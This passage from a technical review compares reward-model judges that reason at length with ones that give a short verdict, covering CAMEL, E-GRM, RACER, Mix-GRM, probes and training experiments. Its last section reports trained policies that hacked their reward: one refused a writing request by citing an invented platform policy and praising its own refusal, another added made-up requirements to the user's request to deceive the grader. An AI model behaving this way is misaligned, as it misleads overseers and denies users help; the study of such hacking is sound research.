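On the hard cases, the one-token model beats Bradley-Terry by 16.3 points, and reasoning adds only another 2.9. Telling the model what to look for seems to make it less swayed by attractive style, while adding almost no time. Reasoning mainly helps on RM-Bench's maths (from 81.9% to 92.0%) and code (from 70.4% to 77.0%), while accuracy on chat falls from 85.3% to 80.4%. The one-token model's base is more than twice as large as the reasoning model's and from a different family, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace.

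The one-token results also depend on choosing a suitable principle. Wang and colleagues chose one for each category of test cases. Using "accuracy of information" for every category lowers the score to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench, where it is only two points above Bradley-Terry. Some of their choices are odd, such as "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions, since it has little to do with whether an answer is logically correct. If they picked it because it scored well, the 76.3% on JudgeBench overstates what a user could expect on new questions.

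A smaller one-token model, with 8 billion parameters, is much weaker. It scores 72.5% on RM-Bench and 64.0% on JudgeBench, about one point above a Bradley-Terry model of the same size on each benchmark. RewardAnything, a reasoning judge of the same size, scores 83.1% on RM-Bench. A small judge may therefore need to write an evaluation before giving its verdict even if a large one doesn't, at least without task-specific training like DirectJudge's.

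Skipping the reasoning also means the reward model takes less compute to train. The one-token model took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, and the reasoning model took 512 hours.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used the reasoning model to train Qwen3-32B as the policy. They also used the one-token model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives scores on three benchmarks of general chat quality before and after training.

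| Policy and reward model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Bradley-Terry | 9.38 → 9.45 | 44.0 → 47.5 | 67.6 → 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, principle with reasoning | 9.38 → 9.50 | 44.0 → 55.6 | 67.6 → 70.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, principle with one token | 8.29 → 9.17 | 5.7 → 11.9 | 52.5 → 59.2 |

The Llama policy trained with the one-token model ends up much weaker than the Qwen policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model's lack of reasoning. The results don't support that explanation, because Llama was already far behind Qwen before training. Llama also improved more than Qwen on two of the three benchmarks, though it had more room to improve. A fair test would train the same policy with both reward models.

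### Reading the judgment from inside a small model

A model's internal state may also support a better judgment than its output suggests. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state after the model has processed a response and one criterion. Using a probe leaves the model unchanged. The paper compared the probe with the model's generated yes-or-no verdict and with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", using GPT-4o's decisions on science questions as the standard.

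For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the generated verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.443, the probabilities 0.449 and the probe 0.835. The probe scored higher partly because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels and the model was not. Fine-tuning the model on such labels raised its generated verdicts' macro F1 to 0.708, still well below the probe's.

Xie and colleagues also tested Rubric-RM on pairs of responses from the same science data. Its best accuracy was 67.0% when they counted only outputs with a readable verdict, and 48.7% when they counted the others as errors. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe scored 88.8% on these pairs. The comparison favours the probe because it had trained on this kind of data, but it also shows that a written evaluation is useless as a reward if a program can't find a verdict in it.

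The probe also worked as a reward. GRPO with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while GRPO with verdicts generated by an 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594. GPT-4o graded the final policies and had also labelled the probe's training data, which may have given the probe an advantage. Larger probes agreed better with GPT-4o on fixed responses but produced weaker policies, and the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter probe scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that this probe's rewards were too often near the maximum, so GRPO had little variation to learn from.

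Judging took 25 hours in total with the generative judge and 2.3 with the small probe, which was 10.7 times as fast. The difference in model size would explain a factor of almost five. The whole training run was only 1.26 times as fast with the probe, because the judge's calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate responses and update.

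## CAMEL, E-GRM, RACER and Mix-GRM: reasoning only where it helps

DirectJudge always skips the written evaluation, and loses accuracy mainly on the hardest chat comparisons. CAMEL, E-GRM and RACER skip it only when a short verdict is likely to be right. To decide this, CAMEL uses the probability of the judge's first verdict, E-GRM uses the agreement among several quick answers, and RACER uses a separate model that predicts when reasoning is worth the extra computation. Mix-GRM always writes an evaluation but varies the kind of reasoning by task.

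Results from CAMEL, E-GRM, RACER and Mix-GRM suggest that long reasoning helps most in maths. The evidence for code is more mixed, and some chat comparisons also need careful checking.

### CAMEL: a threshold on the first verdict

The CAMEL judge is built on Qwen3-14B. It reads the prompt and both responses and immediately outputs A or B. Zhu and colleagues measure its confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts:

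$$c(x) = \big|\log P(\text{A} \mid x) - \log P(\text{B} \mid x)\big|.$$

The judge keeps its first verdict if $c(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it writes a reflection and gives a second verdict, which replaces the first. The default threshold of 5 is strict, requiring one verdict to be about 148 times as probable as the other (99.3% against 0.7%). Measuring confidence adds no computation, because the judge already needs both probabilities to choose its first verdict.

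One RM-Bench question is about F-centres, defects that give some crystals their colour. One response correctly describes an electron trapped where a negative ion is missing, while the other says the missing ion is positive. CAMEL's first verdict favoured the wrong response with a confidence of 1.62, or a probability of about 83%. That was below the threshold, so CAMEL wrote a reflection, found the error and changed its verdict.

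CAMEL's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones, but its probabilities are far too high. When confidence was above the threshold, its first verdicts were wrong in 3.0% of cases on RewardBench, 12.5% on RM-Bench and 22.9% on JudgeBench, while a well-calibrated judge would be wrong less than 0.7% of the time. Below the threshold, the error rates were 19.0%, 37.3% and 42.9%.

A user therefore has to choose the threshold by testing it on labelled cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest a small validation set is enough. They found that accuracy also rises with confidence in six other language models, so the method isn't specific to Qwen. But training lowered CAMEL's confidence, so a threshold chosen for one version of a judge may not suit the next.

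The judge applies its fixed list of criteria in order, first rejecting responses that are unsafe, inaccurate or off topic, then preferring the more comprehensive and helpful one. Because the list is fixed, the judge doesn't have to write a rubric, but it also has no reminder of requirements specific to a request, such as a limit of two paragraphs. None of CAMEL's three benchmarks focuses on such requirements. A stored rubric could be added to the prompt without lengthening the output, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

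### Training with forced first verdicts

A judge that has just written "A" may use its reflection to justify A. To discourage this, Zhu and colleagues include every training pair twice, once with the first verdict forced to A and once with it forced to B. One of the two forced verdicts is always wrong, so the judge has to learn when to change its verdict. As with RM-R1, GRPO rewards only the correctness of the final verdict. Training applies this reward to the reflection and the final verdict, but not to the first verdict, which the judge learned earlier by imitating the labels.

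Zhu and colleagues have weak evidence for their claim that the forced verdicts are crucial. They trained a second judge with GRPO without forced verdicts, and gave it twice as many rollouts to make the comparison fair. When both judges reflected on every case, CAMEL averaged 82.9% and the second judge 82.7%. The second judge scored 2.8 points lower than CAMEL on RewardBench and 2.6 points higher on JudgeBench.

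Reinforcement learning itself matters much more, because reflection is of little use if the judge hasn't learned to correct itself. When the judge was trained by imitation alone, reflecting on every case raised the average only from 76.0% to 76.4%.

### What the threshold saves

Suppose the judge reflects on a share $p$ of cases and a reflection has $L$ tokens on average. Every case needs one token for the first verdict, so the expected number of written tokens is

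$$1 + pL.$$

On RewardBench, CAMEL reflects on 32.7% of cases and writes an average of 298 tokens per case, which implies about 909 tokens per reflection. Its overall average is about a third of the roughly 900 tokens in an RM-R1 trace on the same benchmark. The next table gives CAMEL's accuracy with and without the threshold.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
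| Reflecting below the threshold | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 |
| Always reflecting | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 |
| Share of cases with a reflection | 32.7% | 41.3% | 66.1% |
| Average tokens with the threshold | 298 | 505 | 1,114 |

With the threshold, CAMEL keeps 83% of the gain from reflection on RewardBench, 76% on RM-Bench and 61% on JudgeBench. The version that always reflects averages 82.9%, the paper's headline figure. The selective version averages 81.1%, still 1.4 points above the best scalar model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters.

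The value of $L$ also depends on the threshold. Zhu and colleagues report results for three thresholds, but the accuracies at the default setting differ from their main results by two or three points, and they don't explain why.

| Threshold | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.5%, 105 tokens | 81.3%, 219 tokens | 65.6%, 610 tokens |
| 5 | 94.2%, 298 tokens | 84.9%, 505 tokens | 67.1%, 1,114 tokens |
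| 7 | 94.3%, 560 tokens | 87.2%, 784 tokens | 66.0%, 1,459 tokens |

On RewardBench, the average reflection has about 1,010 tokens at a threshold of 3 and 750 at a threshold of 7. The least certain verdicts get the longest reflections, so halving the share of cases with a reflection saves less than half of the tokens.

The best threshold also varies by benchmark. On RewardBench, a threshold of 3 scores 0.7 points lower than a threshold of 5 but uses almost two-thirds fewer tokens. On RM-Bench, raising it to 7 adds 2.3 points. On JudgeBench, the same change adds 345 tokens per case and lowers accuracy by 1.1 points.

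The paper gives no token count for reflecting on every case. If reflections above a threshold of 7 were as long as those between 5 and 7, the average would be about 720 tokens on RewardBench, 980 on RM-Bench and 1,610 on JudgeBench. The default threshold would then save 59%, 48% and 31% of the tokens, with the smallest saving on the hardest questions. The saving in machine time would be smaller, about 47% on RewardBench, because the judge still has to read every case. This figure uses the earlier estimate that reading 1,024 tokens takes as much batched machine time as writing 180.

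In a training run, skipping reflections frees GPUs but doesn't shorten the wait for the longest reflection in the batch. The share $p$ could also be higher than on a benchmark, because rollouts from the same policy are often more alike than the pairs that benchmark designers choose.

### Why short verdicts lose most on RM-Bench

Always reflecting adds 9.4 points on RM-Bench, compared with 2.3 on RewardBench and 6.4 on JudgeBench. Zhu and colleagues don't break these gains down by domain, but the error rates suggest why they differ. On RewardBench, the one-token verdict is wrong in fewer than 10% of cases, so there is little to correct. JudgeBench has many more errors, but its questions are so difficult that reflection removes only 18% of them, compared with 37% on RM-Bench. Many of the RM-Bench cases, like the one about F-centres, contain an error that a judge misses in a quick verdict but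 can find by checking carefully.

The same difference appears in the judge's most confident errors. When Zhu and colleagues made the judge reflect even though its confidence was above the threshold, it corrected 385 of 877 wrong verdicts on RM-Bench (44%), but only 10 of 61 on RewardBench (16%) and 8 of 48 on JudgeBench (17%).

In the RLBFF comparison, the reasoning model did better than the one-token model on maths and code in RM-Bench but worse on chat.

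Part of the accuracy CAMEL loses with a short verdict may be due to how it trains that verdict rather than to the verdict's length. The judge trained without forced verdicts scored 83.5% on RM-Bench when prompted for only a verdict, 8.7 points above CAMEL's one-token verdict and within a point of CAMEL's score when it always reflects. Reinforcement learning had rewarded this judge's only verdict, but not CAMEL's first verdict. On JudgeBench, however, reflection clearly helped this judge, raising its score from 62.9% to 74.2%.

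The RM-Bench result calls for some caution because the same judge scored 72.7% before reinforcement learning, and a gain of almost 11 points is surprising if it still wrote nothing before the verdict. A count of the tokens it generated would show whether it did. If the result holds, anyone building such a system should train the short verdict as carefully as the reflection.

### E-GRM: comparing five quick answers

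*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces E-GRM, which measures uncertainty by sampling. It generates five answers to the same input in parallel, with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it generates several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model chooses the best one.

Checking whether sampled answers agree works well when there are many possible wrong answers. If four of five attempts at a maths problem arrive at 72, the answer is probably right. A pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so agreement is much weaker evidence. A judge guessing at random would give the same verdict at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases. Reading the probabilities of the two verdicts directly, as CAMEL does, is more precise and needs one answer instead of five.

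Xue and colleagues measured E-GRM's savings on MATH, a set of competition problems, 58% of which it treated as easy. They report that, compared with always reasoning, E-GRM cut latency by 62% and arithmetic operations by 49%, but the table they refer to shows smaller savings.

| Version, on MATH | Accuracy | Arithmetic (trillion operations) | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GRM | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 s |
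| Always reasoning | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 s |
| Always reasoning, without the scoring model | 69.1 | 23.7 | 3.6 s |

A drop from 3.4 seconds to 2.2 is a 35% cut, and a drop from 3.6 to 2.2 is a 39% cut. Arithmetic falls by about a third, from 23.4 to 15.7. The reported reductions look like increases stated as decreases, since 23.4 is 49% more than 15.7, and 3.6 is about 64% more than 2.2, close enough to the reported 62% that rounding could explain the difference.

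The five quick answers seem to account for some of the missing savings. If E-GRM skips long reasoning on 58% of problems, the other 42% should need about 42% of the original arithmetic, but the measured figure is 67%. The difference of 25 percentage points has to come from the quick answers and any extra length of reasoning on hard problems. Xue and colleagues put the overhead of the parallel answers at less than 5% of the latency of a single generation. Even if that is right, latency doesn't reflect most of the added arithmetic, because the five answers run at the same time.

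The expected number of written tokens is

$$Ms + pKL,$$

where $M$ is the number of quick answers, $s$ their length, $p$ the share of hard cases, and $K$ the number of long chains written for each hard case. With five answers of 50 tokens, $p = 0.42$ and one chain of 1,000 tokens, the total is 670, a saving of a third over always writing the chain. But the paper's implementation details specify eight chains for each hard case. The total is then 3,610 tokens, which is less than half of the 8,000 needed to write eight chains every time but far more than an ordinary reasoning judge writes.

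The implementation details also describe a different way of finding hard cases. The system generates one answer instead of five in parallel, and treats the case as hard if that answer contains a chain of reasoning. It's unclear which method produced the measured times. The measurements also call for caution because the paper reports the same accuracy for E-GRM, 78.4%, on MATH with both a 7-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model, and again on a separate set of 500 reasoning problems.

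E-GRM's 32-billion-parameter model scored 91.5% on RewardBench and 79.2% on RM-Bench, two benchmarks for judging responses. Both scores are 0.1 points higher than those reported for RM-R1 with the same type and size of base model. The paper measures speed only on solving problems, not on judging responses, so it doesn't show whether E-GRM achieved these scores with much less computation, which would be a good result.

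### RACER: choosing when to reason on a budget

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with long reasoning switched on and off. The judges are Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and no special training for judging. With reasoning off, the judge still writes a short explanation before its verdict, so the comparison is between short and long traces. The last column gives the ratio of tokens with reasoning on to tokens with it off.

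| Judge | Short explanation | Long reasoning | Relative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 |

Reasoning helps all three models, but the 4-billion-parameter model with short explanations is more accurate than the smallest model with long reasoning. It also needs only about an eighth as much computation to generate its output, assuming short explanations are about equally long in both models.

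Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, the largest gains from reasoning were in maths and coding. Gains on safety and knowledge questions were small, and accuracy sometimes fell. One maths question was how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because there are 7 multiples of 7 in that range and 49 contributes a second factor. The short evaluation led to the wrong choice, a detailed response that miscounted the contribution of 49. The long evaluation included the calculation and led to the correct choice. In another case, one response attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The error was caught in both evaluations, so the extra reasoning was unnecessary.

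A *router* can try to tell such cases apart before any judging starts. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, RACER, an embedding model turns the prompt and the two responses into vectors. A small neural network reads the vectors and chooses whether to switch reasoning on. Let $a$ be this choice for case $z$, $r(z,a)$ be 1 if the resulting verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and $c(z,a)$ the number of tokens relative to a short explanation. Before any adjustment for new kinds of data, the router solves

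$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(z,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)] \le C,$$

where $\pi$ is the router's rule for choosing $a$ and $C$ is the budget. During training, the budget becomes a price $\lambda$ on tokens. The router learns to use reasoning roughly when

$$r(z, \text{long}) - r(z, \text{short}) > \lambda\,\big[c(z, \text{long}) - c(z, \text{short})\big],$$

with the two accuracies estimated from similar cases. If the router spends too much, $\lambda$ rises and it becomes more selective. If the budget is generous, $\lambda$ falls towards zero.

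The budget applies to the average over the training cases, so a different mix of cases can push the average over budget. Reasoning took 11.2 times as many tokens as a short explanation on one general dataset, but 3.4 times as many on a safety dataset. A router trained only on safety cases would underestimate the cost elsewhere. RACER therefore gives extra weight during training to cases with wrong verdicts or high costs. For accuracy, the weight of case $i$ is proportional to $\exp((\bar r - r_i)/t)$, where $\bar r$ is the average accuracy and $t$ sets the strength of the effect. The main benchmark tests used $t = 1$, which gives a case with a wrong verdict about 2.7 times the weight of one with a right verdict. They did not give extra weight to costly cases.

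Zhang and colleagues also tested RACER with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct giving the short judgments and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning giving the long ones. The random router used reasoning about as often as RACER but chose the cases at random.

| Budget | RACER accuracy | RACER cost | Random accuracy | Random cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasoning | 67.3 | 1.00 | | |
| 2.0 | 79.4 | 2.05 | 73.0 | 2.44 |
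| 2.5 | 80.4 | 2.45 | 75.0 | 2.88 |
| 3.0 | 80.9 | 2.89 | 76.1 | 3.15 |
| Always reasoning | 79.9 | 4.12 | | |

RACER can use half the tokens and come within 0.6 points of the accuracy of always reasoning, and with 60% of the tokens it is slightly more accurate. A router can beat always reasoning because it leaves the short judge some cases that the reasoning judge would get wrong.

Some of this advantage disappears when the router's own computation is included. The table counts only the judges' tokens, but the 4-billion-parameter embedding model must also process the prompt and both responses for every comparison. This would take about as much batched machine time as generating 180 tokens with a judge of similar size. CAMEL avoids this extra pass because its confidence measure comes from the judge itself.

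Other routers also come close to RACER. At a budget of 4 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge, RACER reached 85.8% and RouteLLM-MF reached 84.7%, both at a cost of 3.4. Asking the judge whether it needed to reason didn't work, because it answered yes in at least 99.5% of cases and the cost was the same as for always reasoning.

### Mix-GRM: many criteria or one careful solution

A judge can also reason at length in the wrong way. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between *breadth* (assessing many criteria side by side) and *depth* (working through the problem before judging the responses). They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to do one or the other, and another version, Mix-GRM, to do both.

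Mix-GRM's training examples start as ordinary evaluations by DeepSeek-V3. A language model splits each evaluation into units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a decision on which response is better. To make a breadth example, the model merges the units from two independent evaluations of the same case and removes duplicates. To make a depth example, it first solves the task itself, then reassesses at most three criteria in light of its solution. Mix-GRM trains on 9,000 examples, using breadth examples for preference tasks such as chat and depth examples for correctness tasks such as maths. Reinforcement learning on about 21,000 more pairs then rewards correct verdicts, regardless of reasoning style.

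The table gives average accuracy on the two kinds of task, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Style | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluation | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

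Before reinforcement learning, using the wrong style lowers accuracy compared with an ordinary evaluation, by 2.0 points for breadth on correctness and 2.3 points for depth on preference. *Beyond Length Scaling* concludes that the value of each style depends strictly on the task. After reinforcement learning, this holds only for breadth, which scores 4.9 points below an ordinary evaluation on correctness. Depth does as well as breadth on preference, so it would be the safer choice for a judge with only one style.

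Length doesn't explain these differences. The depth judge writes 702 tokens on average, the breadth judge 824 and Mix-GRM 731, so Mix-GRM makes better use of a similar number of tokens. During reinforcement learning, it also learns when to use each style without labels. The share of test cases in which its style matched the kind of task rose from 73% before this stage to 95% after.

In one preference case, the user asks a question in Japanese about Afghanistan and Pakistan, and one response is in English and the other in Japanese. The breadth judge listed language as a criterion and chose the Japanese response, while the depth judge focused on the historical content and chose the English one. The depth judge did better on a chemistry question about which reaction is most likely. It solved the problem and found the mistake in a longer response that the breadth judge favored.

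Using fewer criteria can improve accuracy, even when judging preference. In a test that merged four evaluations, keeping only the ten most frequent criteria gave higher accuracy than keeping them all, probably because the rare ones added more noise than information. This supports using short rubrics for accuracy as well as speed.

### Which tasks need long reasoning?

Results for individual tasks give a less tidy division than preference and correctness. These are the scores after reinforcement learning.

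| Task | Ordinary | Breadth | Depth | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench maths | 86.4 | 69.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| RM-Bench maths | 78.1 | 70.6 | 81.4 | 82.5 |
| RewardBench code | 93.2 | 96.3 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| RM-Bench code | 61.7 | 58.0 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| RM-Bench chat | 68.5 | 70.1 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| RMB helpfulness | 73.8 | 79.2 | 75.4 | 78.1 |

The difference is clearest on maths, where depth leads breadth by almost 20 points on RewardBench and 11 on RM-Bench. This agrees with the RRM experiment, in which long reasoning helped on maths and code but not on the harder chat prompts. On code, the better style depends on the benchmark.

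The most interesting exception is RM-Bench chat, which *Beyond Length Scaling* classes as preference even though depth leads breadth by 5.5 points. This is probably because its wrong responses often contain a subtle factual error, as in the example about Schrödinger's cat. The advantage of depth depends on whether the judge has to check something to identify the better response, and the topic is only a rough guide to that.

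The paper also reports maths scores for both Rubric-RM and reasoning judges, which the OpenRubrics evaluation left out. On RM-Bench maths, Rubric-RM-8B scored 59.8%, the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B 72.7% and the DeepSeek version 85.8%. On RMB's helpfulness cases, the order was reversed, with Rubric-RM at 77.5%, the Qwen version at 65.1% and the DeepSeek version at 63.2%. A rubric written from the prompt alone works much like breadth reasoning, because it can't do a calculation for the judge.

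These differences barely affected policies trained with DPO. In the Mix-GRM paper's experiment, each judge compared all pairs among five responses to each of 50,000 prompts, and Llama-3-8B was then trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. The policy averaged 45.0% on four maths benchmarks before DPO, 45.9% after training on Rubric-RM's labels, 45.8% with labels from the Qwen version of RM-R1, and 46.4% with Mix-GRM's. The best and worst responses are probably easy to tell apart, so a judge's mistakes on closer pairs matter less here.

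The simplest way to decide when to reason would be to switch reasoning on for maths and off for everything else. Xue and colleagues tested a similar rule, based on words such as "calculate" and "prove", on their 500 reasoning problems. It scored 70.5%, against 75.1% for always reasoning. A better classifier could do better, but it would still miss chat cases with subtle errors.

A confidence threshold can find some of those cases, but it misses mistakes made with high confidence. In a chemistry question from JudgeBench, two responses differ only in the last step of a calculation. CAMEL's first verdict was wrong with a confidence of 7.50, or a probability of over 99.9%, so it didn't reflect. When forced to, it redid the step and chose the correct response. In another confident mistake, CAMEL preferred a refusal to helpful advice on demolishing one's own building, and forced reflection repeated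 the mistake. Always reasoning on calculations and using a threshold for the rest would have caught the first error and avoided the unhelpful reflection on the second.

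## Judges with and without reasoning as the reward in training

If a judge overrates one kind of response, a policy trained against it learns to write more of them, so an error that matters in only a few cases of a fixed benchmark can affect most rollouts in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges with and without reasoning. By their main measure, policies kept improving only when the judge reasoned at length. But the highest-scoring policies had learned to deceive the model that graded them, and a later study with a different grader got better policies from judges that wrote only a verdict.

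### One model as teacher and examiner

The study's *gold standard* is gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It produced the labels used to train the judges and later graded the policies, so both are measured against the same standard. Any gap between a judge's scores and the gold scores counts as the judge's error.

To make the labels, gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length about responses to general instructions and scored each one from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO. For a correct score $s$ and a predicted score $\hat{s}$, the reward was

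$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if the judge gave no valid score. A judge that was two points off still got 0.95. This stage mainly fixed the format, cutting the share of malformed outputs, such as endless repetition, from 5–10% to below 1%.

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b graded the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

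A full run took about 120 hours, with 32 A100 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge, so the judge used about 3,800 GPU-hours.

### Scores during training

Every policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge eventually got very high rewards from that judge. Under the gold standard, the policies trained with the non-reasoning judge fell to a very low score. Those trained with the reasoning judge peaked higher, then also declined as training went on, but by less.

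Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline in gold scores. Most policies reached the maximum reward of 9, and their gold scores peaked higher and later as the judge grew. But even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end. Liu and colleagues also tried a common remedy, penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model. They tested four strengths of this penalty with the Llama policy and the largest judge, and none prevented the decline.

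With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising along with the training reward. They rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge thus appeared to succeed where a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had failed.

### A rubric or a shorter trace instead

Liu and colleagues also tested two alternatives to long reasoning that use less compute. In the first, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge received a rubric for each prompt, both during its own training and while it scored the policies. gpt-oss-120b wrote the rubrics without seeing the responses, so a training run could store and reuse them.

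In the second, they shortened the traces. The gold-standard model can reason with low, medium or high effort, and judges trained on the three kinds of trace wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens respectively. All the shorter traces used for training reached the same score as the high-effort ones, so their labels were no worse.

The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It also includes reasoning judges trained with reinforcement learning (RL) alone, without any of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

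| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Severe decline |
| 14B, score only, with rubric | 89.7 | Similar decline |
| 8B, 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Decline |
| 8B, 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 982 |
| 8B, 982 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning from RL alone | 86.0 | Decline |
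| 4B, imitation of long reasoning, then RL | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning from RL alone | 85.1 | Decline |

Agreement on fixed responses does not predict these results well. The judge with a rubric has the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it still declined. The two 4-billion-parameter judges are less than a point apart in agreement but had opposite results. Both successful judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's long traces. Reasoning without this training wasn't enough, since the original Qwen3-4B improved the policies only slightly when used as a reasoning judge.

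Taken at face value, these results count against replacing long reasoning with a rubric. But they don't rule out a system like Rubric-RM, which adds a written evaluation of several hundred tokens to its rubric, because the study's judge with a rubric wrote only a score and its judges with short traces had no rubric.

### What the best-scoring policies wrote

In one test, the user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned this kind of request.

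The gold-standard model treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the trained model's responses and found the same strategy throughout. The judging prompt already included a warning about responses written to get a high score, and rewriting it to target this trick didn't help.

The strategy also inflated the scores from GPT-4.1, the judge used for Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, between DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on its hard prompts. The other two policies did less well than the Llama policy.

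A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, learned a trick that worked on both parts of the benchmark. When a user asked for a script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds, the policy's response included a rewritten request with made-up requirements, such as two specific headings and a particular last word, and then met them. GPT-4.1 treated these requirements as the user's own and marked down the competing response for ignoring them. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one because each rollout had to be compared with all the others. At that rate, a 1,200-step run would take a month instead of five days.

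So policies trained with reasoning judges also hacked the reward, and their high gold scores reflect a weakness that the judge and the gold standard share. This would explain why learning from gpt-oss-120b's traces mattered so much, since a judge that has learned to reason like the grader is likely to accept the same invented policies. Liu and colleagues instead argue that step-by-step supervision makes a better judge. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

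The slow improvement before step 700 may have been real. Having human graders score those earlier policies would show whether long reasoning helps before the policy learns the trick. After that, this kind of failure is harder to notice than the one with non-reasoning judges, because the score that should expose it keeps rising.

### A different grader favours short verdicts

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar experiment on creative writing, with nearly the opposite result. Its gold standard is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gives a verdict without reasoning. The researchers trained this model on Reddit votes on stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts, either to imitate them directly or to reason first, using GRPO.

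The policies were trained with online DPO, which samples new response pairs from the current policy throughout training. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and pairs with conflicting verdicts were excluded from training.

At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained with verdict-only judges had peak gold ratings 126 Elo points higher on average, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Their gold ratings then fell by an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. In one run, a reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 steps while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

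In this experiment, making the judge larger was a better use of computation than having it reason. The next table shows ratings for a 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over the five best points in each run.

| Judge | Verdict only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

Even a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only a verdict did better (1,467) than the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge. A judge didn't always train a stronger policy as it became more accurate, either. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the stronger policy.

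The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, because the gold standard in that study produces no reasoning to imitate. Liu and colleagues also found reward hacking with judges trained only with reinforcement learning.

In one study, the reasoning grader favoured policies trained by judges that had copied its reasoning, and in the other, the verdict-only grader favoured policies trained by verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that preferences shared by the judges and the grader may explain part of their result. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies in two of the settings, and the policies trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

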